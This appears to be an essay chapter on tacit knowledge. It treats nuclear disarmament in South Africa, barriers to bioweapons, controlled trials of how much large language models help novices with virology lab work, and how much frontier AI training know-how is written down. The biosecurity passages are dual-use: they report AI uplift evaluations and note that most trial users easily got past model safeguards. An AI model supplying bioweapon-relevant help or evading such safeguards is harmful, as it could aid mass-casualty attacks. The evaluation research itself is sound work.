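How easily a disarmed state could rearm depends on more than its staff. Ritchie wants disarming states to take apart a system that also includes materials, institutions and meanings, such as the belief that the weapons keep a country safe. Governments have to keep these elements connected, and disarmament disconnects them. In what Ritchie calls "weak decline," a country stops making a technology but the elements survive, so it can put them back together fairly easily. In "strong decline," the elements have disintegrated or been forgotten. He thinks disarmament can be made harder to reverse, but that no process can guarantee a determined state will never rearm. Simple bombs would be easier to bring back than compact missile warheads.

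Ritchie borrows an example from MacKenzie to show what strong decline would mean. Suppose there were no car factories, gasoline or roads, nobody alive had ever driven, and everyone was happy with some other way of getting around. Libraries might still have books on motor mechanics, but in a sense people would have uninvented the car.

South Africa in the 1990s was much closer to weak decline. The meanings and institutions changed most. The border war ended, then apartheid did, and the new democracy presented itself as a supporter of disarmament. The materials and competencies lasted longer. In *Staying the course*, Pretorius (2024) found that South African policymakers understand irreversibility narrowly, as taking the uranium out of military use and letting inspectors monitor it. Pretorius argues that giving up the uranium, and the right to enrich more, would require coordination with similar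 efforts by the nuclear-armed states.

A 2010 paper by Christopher Ford, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, examined the idea that disarmed states could still deter each other by threatening to rebuild their weapons. Ford warned that states might find it very hard to relearn how to build them after a long absence. Some experts told him that people who had never built or tested the existing American designs might barely be able to reproduce them quickly and reliably. Ford saw this as an objection to relying on weaponless deterrence, but Foreign Policy In Focus, which quotes his paper at length, took it as a hopeful sign for disarmament.

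Nobody has tried to restart South Africa's program, so Ford's warning remains untested there. Even a restart would be a weak test, because South Africa's weapons were much simpler than the American missile warheads he had in mind.

An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive American news outlet, argues that the world can get rid of nuclear weapons without forgetting how to build them, because people often abandon technologies but rarely disinvent them. The Stanley company sold more than ten thousand steam cars between 1897 and 1927, and anyone who wanted to could still build one. The essay predicts that people will abandon nuclear weapons too, once enough of them decide that the weapons are dangerous and useless.

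The comparison is weakest for older technologies that had a better replacement. Drivers gave up steam cars for other cars, but states with nuclear weapons have no obvious substitute for them and mostly do not consider them useless. Still, the essay is right about the order of events in South Africa. The government gave up its weapons soon after finishing most of them, when its engineers were probably as skilled as they would ever be, so loss of know-how played no part in the decision.

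Abandonment and forgetting can also work together, since skills fade once a government no longer wants the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi's proposal for uninvention has three parts. In South Africa, the government's interests changed first, and it put its nuclear material under inspection soon afterwards. The third part, the loss of skill, has mostly come with time. Changing the government's interests was unusually easy there because the armed forces had never found a use for the weapons. In a country whose military plans, alliances and national identity depend on its arsenal, far more people would have a reason to keep the skills alive.

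## Biological weapons and the trials of AI help for novices

A country that wants nuclear weapons needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which other governments can try to keep from it. Biological weapons need no ingredient that is as hard to make, so preventing them depends more on how hard it is to acquire the skill. Some analysts argue that much of this skill is tacit and that people cannot get it from published papers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a new test of this argument because a beginner can ask them about an experiment that has just gone wrong, which nobody can do with a paper.

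### Protocols, samples and five years of work

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense specialist at George Mason University, is a leading defender of the argument. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that lack of expertise is the greatest barrier to making biological weapons. Living organisms are sensitive to their surroundings and handling and behave unpredictably, and a program needs people who have learned to cope with that.

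Her main example, which she describes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is the transfer of anthrax production within the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments. The factory took five years to produce the weapon, and the result differed from the original. She reports that the makers of a Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

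Stepnogorsk shows the effect of missing tacit knowledge more clearly than most of the nuclear cases, because the staff had the documents, the samples and a government that wanted them to succeed. But missing tacit knowledge explains only part of the five years. The visitors filled the gaps in what the staff knew, much as Checkhov did in Glasgow. The staff spent the next three years finding out how the process behaved under local conditions, which the visitors could not have known either. That part of the delay is more like the trouble with Fogbank.

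Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also distinguishes the personal knowledge that individuals build up through years of practice from the communal knowledge that a team creates and no single member fully has. How an organization arranges its work can help or hinder people in learning from each other. When a team breaks up, its members keep their personal knowledge, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. If she is right, a program could lose some of its know-how while everyone who worked on it is still alive.

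The distinction between personal and communal knowledge matters for judging how dangerous a former weapons scientist is. A foreign government could acquire a lot of personal knowledge by hiring one person, but to acquire communal knowledge it would have to hire a team and keep it together. In *Bioweapons proliferation*, Kathleen Vogel examined the threat posed by scientists from a Kazakh weapons facility and found existing ideas about tacit knowledge inadequate for assessing that threat or designing policies against it.

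In a 2012 article, also titled *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that similar problems of skill and organization held back the smaller biological programs of South Africa and of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Secrecy made these problems worse, because people who have to hide their work cannot freely share what they learn. Bad management may explain some of the failures, as Hymans argued about Iraq's nuclear program. Historians also cannot count any group that kept its work secret.

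The barrier may also be getting lower. In 2014, Revill and Jefferson complained that discussions of biological weapons often neglected tacit knowledge, which they called a "somewhat slippery" concept. But they also argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it.

### Putting the skill into words

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that safety assessments of AI models rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons, and so create a false sense of security.

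Brent and McKelvey began with Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011 with no scientific training, using information from the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post, explains that Breivik's notes show he had to choose between alternatives and deal with unexpected problems, and could not simply follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey considered his work more complex than the handling of animal viruses. They also reviewed past efforts to document how to construct pathogens, and listed "elements of success" that a model can describe in words. They then held dialogues with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

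In the June 2025 version, Brent and McKelvey also criticized the benchmarks developers rely on, which are standard sets of test questions for comparing models. They thought these did not measure how much AI could help people who already had some skill.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only if people cannot easily put it into words, and they break it down into separate abilities that a model might be able to explain. On this definition, whatever a model explains stops being tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to tips that can be explained. In Collins's later terms, their RAND paper is mainly about relational knowledge, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is also concerned with skills that people acquire only by practicing or by belonging to a team. The two sides could agree about what a model can explain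 and still disagree about how much tacit knowledge remains.

The dialogues cannot settle that, because nobody in them did any laboratory work. Brent is a molecular biologist, so he knows what to ask and can recognize a good answer. A beginner might ask a vaguer question and miss an error in the reply. Breivik did do the work, but his is a single success, and nobody knows how many people have tried something similar and failed. He also worked with chemicals, which are more predictable than living organisms. He had no language model, so his case is evidence about the tacit barrier but not about what AI adds.

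Hooker and colleagues reviewed the research on AI and biological risk and found it immature, often speculative and limited in its methods. They concluded that the available studies did not point to an immediate risk. But studies with these flaws are also weak evidence that no such risk exists.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested the question directly by putting beginners in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. At random, 77 were given access to AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

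The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring genetic material. Together they represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff gave them safety training and four hours' practice with AI models, but no technical help. The organizers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert.

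The AI group could use the leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended.

The main measure was success in all three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily account for the difference. The result is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

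Almost everyone had expected more successes. The organizers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people for predictions beforehand: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

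Other measures slightly favored AI. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the tasks. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site said the main result gave it some confidence that there was no large effect. That seems fair for a typical task, but the trial was too small to support the same conclusion for the whole sequence.

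The control group's results may matter more for the argument about tacit knowledge. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so the researchers had expected it to be hard to learn without a mentor. Yet more than half of the people without AI taught themselves. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video lets a beginner watch an experienced person at work, although it cannot answer questions.

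DNA assembly went badly for a different reason. The models often gave participants the wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right things. These were failures of explicit knowledge, and a later model could correct them without being any better at teaching manual skill.

The trial measured only what AI added to the internet. No group had a human teacher, so the trial cannot show how close AI or the internet came to replacing one. The organizers also supplied a working laboratory and let participants do each task separately from the others. Someone working alone would have to obtain the equipment and make each step work with the next.

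### Similar models, written questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, instead gave 57 beginners written and computer tasks drawn from eight benchmarks. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and typically did one long task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

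With AI, beginners' average accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high as without it (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, beginners scored 5 percent without AI and 28 percent with it, while experts without AI scored 22 percent. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

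The models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent, and beginners using them scored 25 percent. Zhang and colleagues think some participants trusted the models too little.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the AI group scored 53 percent and the control group 58 percent. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suggest that this left participants only to interpret it, with nothing to search for. If so, much of AI's benefit on other tasks may have come from helping people find explicit knowledge. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

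The overall effect is much clearer than any effect in the laboratory trial, but only ten people answered the written questions, a few of them found some of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they had access to AI.

### Why a good answer may not help at the bench

The two trials used many of the same models, so model quality cannot explain why AI seemed to help so much more on paper than in the laboratory. The laboratory trial could have missed a moderate benefit, but there are also good reasons to expect AI to help less there.

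A written question about a failed experiment already contains part of the answer, because an expert has chosen the observations that matter and described them in technical terms. A beginner may not notice that a dish of cells has gone wrong, and one who does must still decide what to tell the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may also be unable to recognize a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. In their trial, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph.

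If a beginner follows the advice and the experiment still fails, the beginner can't easily tell whether the advice was wrong or the handling was clumsy. The Glasgow physicists kept going because they trusted the Russians. A beginner has less reason to trust a model that has already made mistakes. In the laboratory trial, the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the last.

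Misplaced confidence is also a bigger problem in a laboratory, where a mistake can waste days of work, than on a test, where it loses a mark. Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with AI averaged only about 45 percent on answers they said they were completely certain of.

Written tests are still useful, mainly when a model does badly on them, because a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much help in the laboratory. A high score does not settle whether the model would help there. One of the laboratory trial's researchers explains in a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, that companies used low scores to help rule out danger until models began to beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks.

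### Newer models, tested on paper

The laboratory result is already old for this field. METR notes that developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on three of the biosecurity group SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks than any model the group had tested before, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Wrong sequences and materials held back the participants in 2025, so a more accurate model might have helped them considerably. People may also get better at using the models, and other companies can build tools that make the models more useful. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

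However, higher scores on written tests did not predict success at the bench in 2025, so they cannot show how a beginner would do with a newer model. Finding that out requires another laboratory trial, and METR recommends running one about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but METR thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them well.

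AI companies' own assessments are more recent, but most of the human trials in them go no further than written plans. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos 5. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, had used the model to try to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high help with most steps, and the least help with acquiring and producing the agent. All the plans turned out to have critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. It reported a significant benefit, but a comparison group of three is too small to show how large the benefit was.

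For the system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic gave five biologists with PhDs, each working with an AI specialist, 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and the other three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams had beaten all the teams with plant disease specialists.

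These results suggest that a model can give trained biologists much of what a specialist in a neighboring field knows. They are weak evidence of what it can do for beginners. Anthropic does not describe a comparison group without AI for the September exercise, and nobody had to carry out the plans. Testers of Mythos 5.1 also found that it got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten and guessed some figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic said it could not be sure whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon, and applied safeguards as if it would.

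### What a model could pass on

Collins's five kinds of knowledge that contact can pass on help to show where a model could replace a visit. A model can supply concealed knowledge if somebody has published it, perhaps in an old thesis or a forum post, but not a trick that every expert has kept quiet. The model's developer can also conceal the knowledge again with safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for Mythos. In 2025, safeguards were not much of an obstacle to the AI users in Zhang and colleagues' trial, about 90 percent of whom gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

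An AI model probably helps most with mismatched salience, where the expert does not realize what the newcomer needs to hear. Beginners can ask it many naive questions, and it may mention something that a paper left out as too obvious. That would fit the AI group's better progress through individual laboratory steps. But the model's help depends on what the user tells it, and a physicist who had stood the laser's capacitor on the bench would probably not have thought to mention the length of the lead.

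Text alone cannot convey ostensive knowledge, which people pass on by pointing or demonstrating. A model that can interpret photographs comes closer, since it can assess whether a user's cells look healthy. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more pictures did better at cell culture, and in 2025 videos seem to have conveyed more of this knowledge.

Unrecognized knowledge is missing from the text that models learn from, because nobody has noticed it. A model might still work out from general physics that a long lead would stop a laser from working, but it would be discovering this rather than passing on what the builders knew. A video could pass on the builders' habit of using a short lead, as a visit can. Uncognizable knowledge includes fluency in language, which a model can use on a beginner's behalf but cannot give to the beginner.

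All this weakens MacKenzie and Spinardi's premise that documents cannot replace tacit knowledge. A model with access to good records could answer many of a newcomer's questions after the people who wrote the records had died. It would help much less with replacing a team's communal knowledge or learning how a process behaves in a new place. At Stepnogorsk, a model might have done some of the visiting scientists' work, but the staff would still have had to run the experiments that took the next three years.

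## Training a frontier AI model: what is written down and what is not

Much laboratory skill goes unrecorded because the work is done by hand. Training an AI model, by contrast, happens almost entirely on computers, which routinely save the code, settings and measurements. Among dangerous technologies, AI ought therefore to be the one whose know-how is most likely to be largely explicit.

Developers make a frontier model in roughly six stages. They gather data, test ideas in small trial runs, and carry out one very large training run. Then they train the model further on feedback and tasks, evaluate it, and serve it to users. Some of the know-how for each stage is public, some is in confidential company files, and the rest seems to depend on judgment that nobody has written down.

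The leading companies publish little about how they train their models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from organizations some way behind the frontier. Their accounts are a good guide to the kinds of knowledge that training requires, but the largest training runs may need skills that smaller ones don't.

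### Data and small trials

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything about its OLMo models, including the weights, data, code, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Anyone can look up which documents went into OLMo and in what proportions. Frontier companies must have equivalent records, since a computer has to read the data from somewhere, so their choice of data is secret rather than tacit knowledge. They are less likely to have written down why they kept some documents and dropped others, which a list of the kept documents does not explain.

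Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's open models, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that work on data often has the most impact. He thinks one of the main bottlenecks is finding people willing to "constantly grind on new data experiments."

Those experiments are mostly ablations, in which a team changes one thing in a small model, trains it briefly, and compares the result with an unchanged version. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes in more than 200 pages how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The main run used 276,480 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that do the training. Ablations and debugging used another 161,280 hours, over half as much as the main run. Most technical reports describe the final recipe and leave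 out most of the unsuccessful trials. A successor with only the final recipe could repeat it but would not know which settings mattered.

Small runs also let developers forecast a large one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one), *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain however large the model became. Once a team has estimated the constants from cheap runs, it can calculate what an expensive run should achieve. OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

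A published formula can still be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper, refitted the formula, and found that the published constants did not match the data. The original team had made a mistake in its fitting. Outsiders found and corrected it using only the paper, which would have been impossible with the laser or the sapphire.

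Combining the changes is harder to reduce to a formula. Ablations mostly test one change at a time, while the large run includes many. Twenty changes can be combined in just over a million ways (2²⁰), so somebody has to guess which ones will work together. Interconnects describes pretraining, the stage that contains the large run, as a few big runs a year that every improvement has to fit into. Lambert doubts that a company can speed this up by adding more people to make the final decisions. Some leaders launch "yolo runs", which include changes that no experiment has yet supported, and he calls managing these well a coveted skill. He also describes organizations that do plenty of good small-scale research but cannot combine it into a leading model.

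This is the part of the process most likely to involve the kind of tacit knowledge MacKenzie and Spinardi found among weapons designers. As in their study, the evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts, some of them off the record. However, a leader whose gamble paid off may have been lucky rather than skilled.

### The large run

In 2022 Meta published an unusually frank account of training OPT-175B, a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. The run took about two months on 992 GPUs, and Meta released the engineers' logbook alongside the paper (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*). The engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. Sometimes the loss, the measure of error that training is supposed to reduce, suddenly shot up. The engineers would then go back to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate, which sets how much the model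 changes at each step. They learned to choose the checkpoint from two warning signs in the measurements. At one point they switched to a different training algorithm mid-run, found that progress stalled, and switched back.

Collins wanted scientists to report how many attempts a success had taken, and the OPT logbook comes close to this. Readers can learn from it that a run in serious trouble may still be worth saving. They can also see what the engineers tried, but often not why they tried one thing before another.

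Within about two years, software had taken over much of the work that Meta's staff did on call in 2022. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, most of them caused by faulty hardware. Engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times, because automated systems handled the rest.

Noticing a problem may be harder to automate when nothing has crashed. After SmolLM3 had trained on about a trillion tokens, the Hugging Face team saw that its test scores were lower than they expected from the results of a smaller predecessor. The loss looked normal. The team had already tested almost every part of its setup in ablations, so it suspected the main untested part, the code that split each layer of the model across several GPUs. That code had given every GPU the same random seed, so pieces of the model that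 should have had different starting values had the same ones. The fix was small, but the team had to restart the run. Without an earlier model for comparison, the team might have continued to the planned 11 trillion tokens.

### From rescuing runs to preventing the failure

The sudden jumps in loss that troubled OPT are an example of a craft problem whose solution was published. In 2022 Google's PaLM team (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, *PaLM*) saw about twenty of them in its largest run. It fixed them by going back about 100 steps and skipping the next few hundred batches of data. The same batches did no harm when the team used them at a different point in training, so the data alone was not the cause, and the team only partly understood why the fix worked.

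One cause turned out to lie in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to others. The model computes a list of *d* numbers called a query, *q*, for one token and a similar list called a key, *k*, for another. It scores the pair as

*s* = *q*·*k*/√*d*

and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the queries and keys grow during training, a few scores can become enormous. One token then gets nearly all the weight, and training can become unstable.

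A Google team reported in 2023 that it had limited the attention scores in a very large image model by rescaling the queries and keys before multiplying them, a method called QK-norm. If each query and key has length √*d*, then *q*·*k* cannot exceed *d*, and the score, *q*·*k*/√*d*, cannot exceed √*d*. With *d* = 128, a common value, the limit is about 11, although models usually also learn a factor that can raise it.

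*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) then showed that raising the learning rate could provoke the same failure in small models, and that QK-norm prevented it there too. Researchers could now study the failure without a giant training run. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a different remedy, which shrinks the relevant weights whenever a score gets too large, and reported training its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

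Collins listed scientific advance as one of the ways a craft becomes routine, and here it took about three years.

Even when a method is published, people may lack the experience to know when they need it. Marin, an open project started at Stanford, posts its plans, code and results as the work proceeds, including the failures. After successfully training a model with 8 billion parameters without QK-norm, a method for stabilizing training, the team also left it out of a model with 32 billion. The larger model's training loss began to spike. The team tried several fixes that did not last, then added QK-norm partway through the run, after which training became steady. QK-norm had been public for about two years, but the team lacked the experience to know that this model would need it. There are thousands of published tricks, and nobody can include them all as a precaution.

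### Feedback, evaluation and serving

After the large training run, developers start post-training, in which the model learns from people's preferences and from tasks that a program can grade. Ai2 published its full recipe for Tülu 3, a post-training project that ran from mid-July to November 21, 2024. According to Interconnects, the team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. It ran at least 80 percent of its experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, where a run normally finished in less than a day. Lambert estimates that two to four focused engineers could now apply the same approach, and that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, and it covers all the resources used in discovery, though only some of what a pioneer discovers is tacit.

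Frontier companies keep their training tasks and grading instructions secret, but these are written down in files. Deciding what the model should be good at and when to stop depends more on judgment. Tülu 3 aimed at about ten evaluations, whereas a frontier laboratory may aim at hundreds, and Lambert says that good practice for balancing so many is far from established. Anyone can download the standard tests, but it takes experience to notice when a team has focused too much on one of them and stopped making real progress.

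Serving a model means running it quickly and cheaply for many users. Its engineering is the most conventional of the six stages, and good free software exists for it. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a description of its serving system and much of the underlying code. The largest companies' systems remain secret. Like any large body of software, they are probably full of local arrangements that seem obvious to the engineers who built them.

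### A few lines of code

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and were a few lines of code. If so, a valuable part of a company's lead is secret rather than tacit, and a departing employee could memorize it. Amodei was asking for government help against espionage, so he had a reason to choose a striking example, but it is plausible because the change that repaired SmolLM3 was about that small.

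An outside investigation supports the view that much of the valuable knowledge is written down. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what the company provided, including measurements from pretraining and later training, scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic could redact this evidence only because someone had put it into words or numbers.

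The same investigation suggests a limit to how much a successor could learn from the files. METR found that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. A rival or public body that obtained all the records would face the same difficulty with less experience.

In Interconnects, Lambert puts more weight on people. He recommends keeping the core team small and, where possible, in one room, because best practice changes so fast. He tells managers not to let anyone become the only person who knows something, but adds that such dependence is partly inevitable "with the best employees holding so much know how." Amodei and Lambert can both be right. A few lines of code may be worth $100 million because a team ran hundreds of failed experiments to find them. A thief would get the lines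 but not the skill that produced them, and would need that skill to find the next ones. How long such secrets keep a company ahead depends on how fast rivals catch up.

### Rebuilding research from the paper

Machine learning has a more direct test than most fields of whether documents are enough to reproduce a result. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI asked AI agents to replicate 20 papers from a leading conference without seeing the original code. They worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 separately graded items. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 percent. On three of the papers, they also tested people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning. The best of three human attempts at each paper averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 percent for OpenAI's o1. The model led in the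 early hours, but the people overtook it after about a day.

The participants might have scored much higher than 41.4 percent with another week, so the shortfall does not measure how much the papers left out. But the papers alone were not quite enough to set the test, and the organizers had to give everyone an extra document for each one, written with its authors' help, to clarify details the paper had left vague. As in the Dutch psychology replications, these details were relational knowledge that the authors could supply when asked.

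The scores rose quickly. Later in 2025, Li, Li and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong reported in *DeepCode* that their system scored 75.9 percent on the same three papers, slightly above the 72.4 percent they gave for the human experts. They used an easier version of the test, which grades the code without running it to see whether the results match. Writing the program that a paper describes is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, but getting it to produce the published result is harder.

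Another test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents one record-holder's code and asked them to match the next record. The agents struggled even when given a detailed description of the improvement. By early 2026, four of the contest's official records credited an AI agent alongside a person.

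Evidence about unpublished knowledge is scarcer and perhaps more relevant. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning task and found that it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would have needed several days to a week to come up with, implement and test those insights. This is small-scale reinvention without a leaked document or contact with the people who knew the answer. However, the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little, and drew overconfident conclusions.

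### Cheap mistakes

Reinvention is easier in AI than in most of the earlier cases because trial and error takes little time or money. The early bomb teams prepared for years for a single test, but someone who doubts a setting in a training recipe can often test it on a small model overnight. The measured result is about as hard to dispute as the smoke from Collins's laser. A successor who had lost the original team's notes could recover many of the details this way without learning what that team had thought.

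The advantage shrinks as the runs get larger. Some faults appear only at full size, and a company that attempts a few big runs a year gets few chances to learn from them. Small trials are therefore likely to restore the knowledge that carries over from small models to large ones much sooner than knowledge of these faults. The method also requires a good supply of chips, and making them takes a great deal of know-how.

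No one has directly measured how much of the know-how at any AI laboratory is unwritten, and it is not obvious what the unit would be. The closest evidence comes from a study of preferences, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 317 million judgments that people had made about texts, such as whether to accept a change to a program. It compared how well a model predicted these judgments from written criteria and after learning from examples of them. In software engineering, the predictions from written criteria fell short by 8 to 28 percent, depending on the task. The gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgment, as Collins's idea of collective knowledge would suggest. But Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge, because they could rule out only some of the other explanations.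 Recognizing good code is also only a small part of knowing how to train a model.

### When AI systems do the work

So far, people and their files have held the know-how. That is changing quickly because AI systems now do a good deal of the work. Anthropic has reported that its Mythos model led its staff to merge eight times as many lines of code, though lines of code are a poor measure of research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Part of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a broad request under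 human supervision.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount in return for three months' access to frontier agents. The staff evidently think much of their colleagues' work no longer depends on those particular people.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed for a follow-up in November complained about AI agents' research judgment. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

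METR's tests show a similar unevenness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate, up from about an hour in early 2025. These tasks have answers that are easy to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving at work that is hard to score, so the gap may not last.

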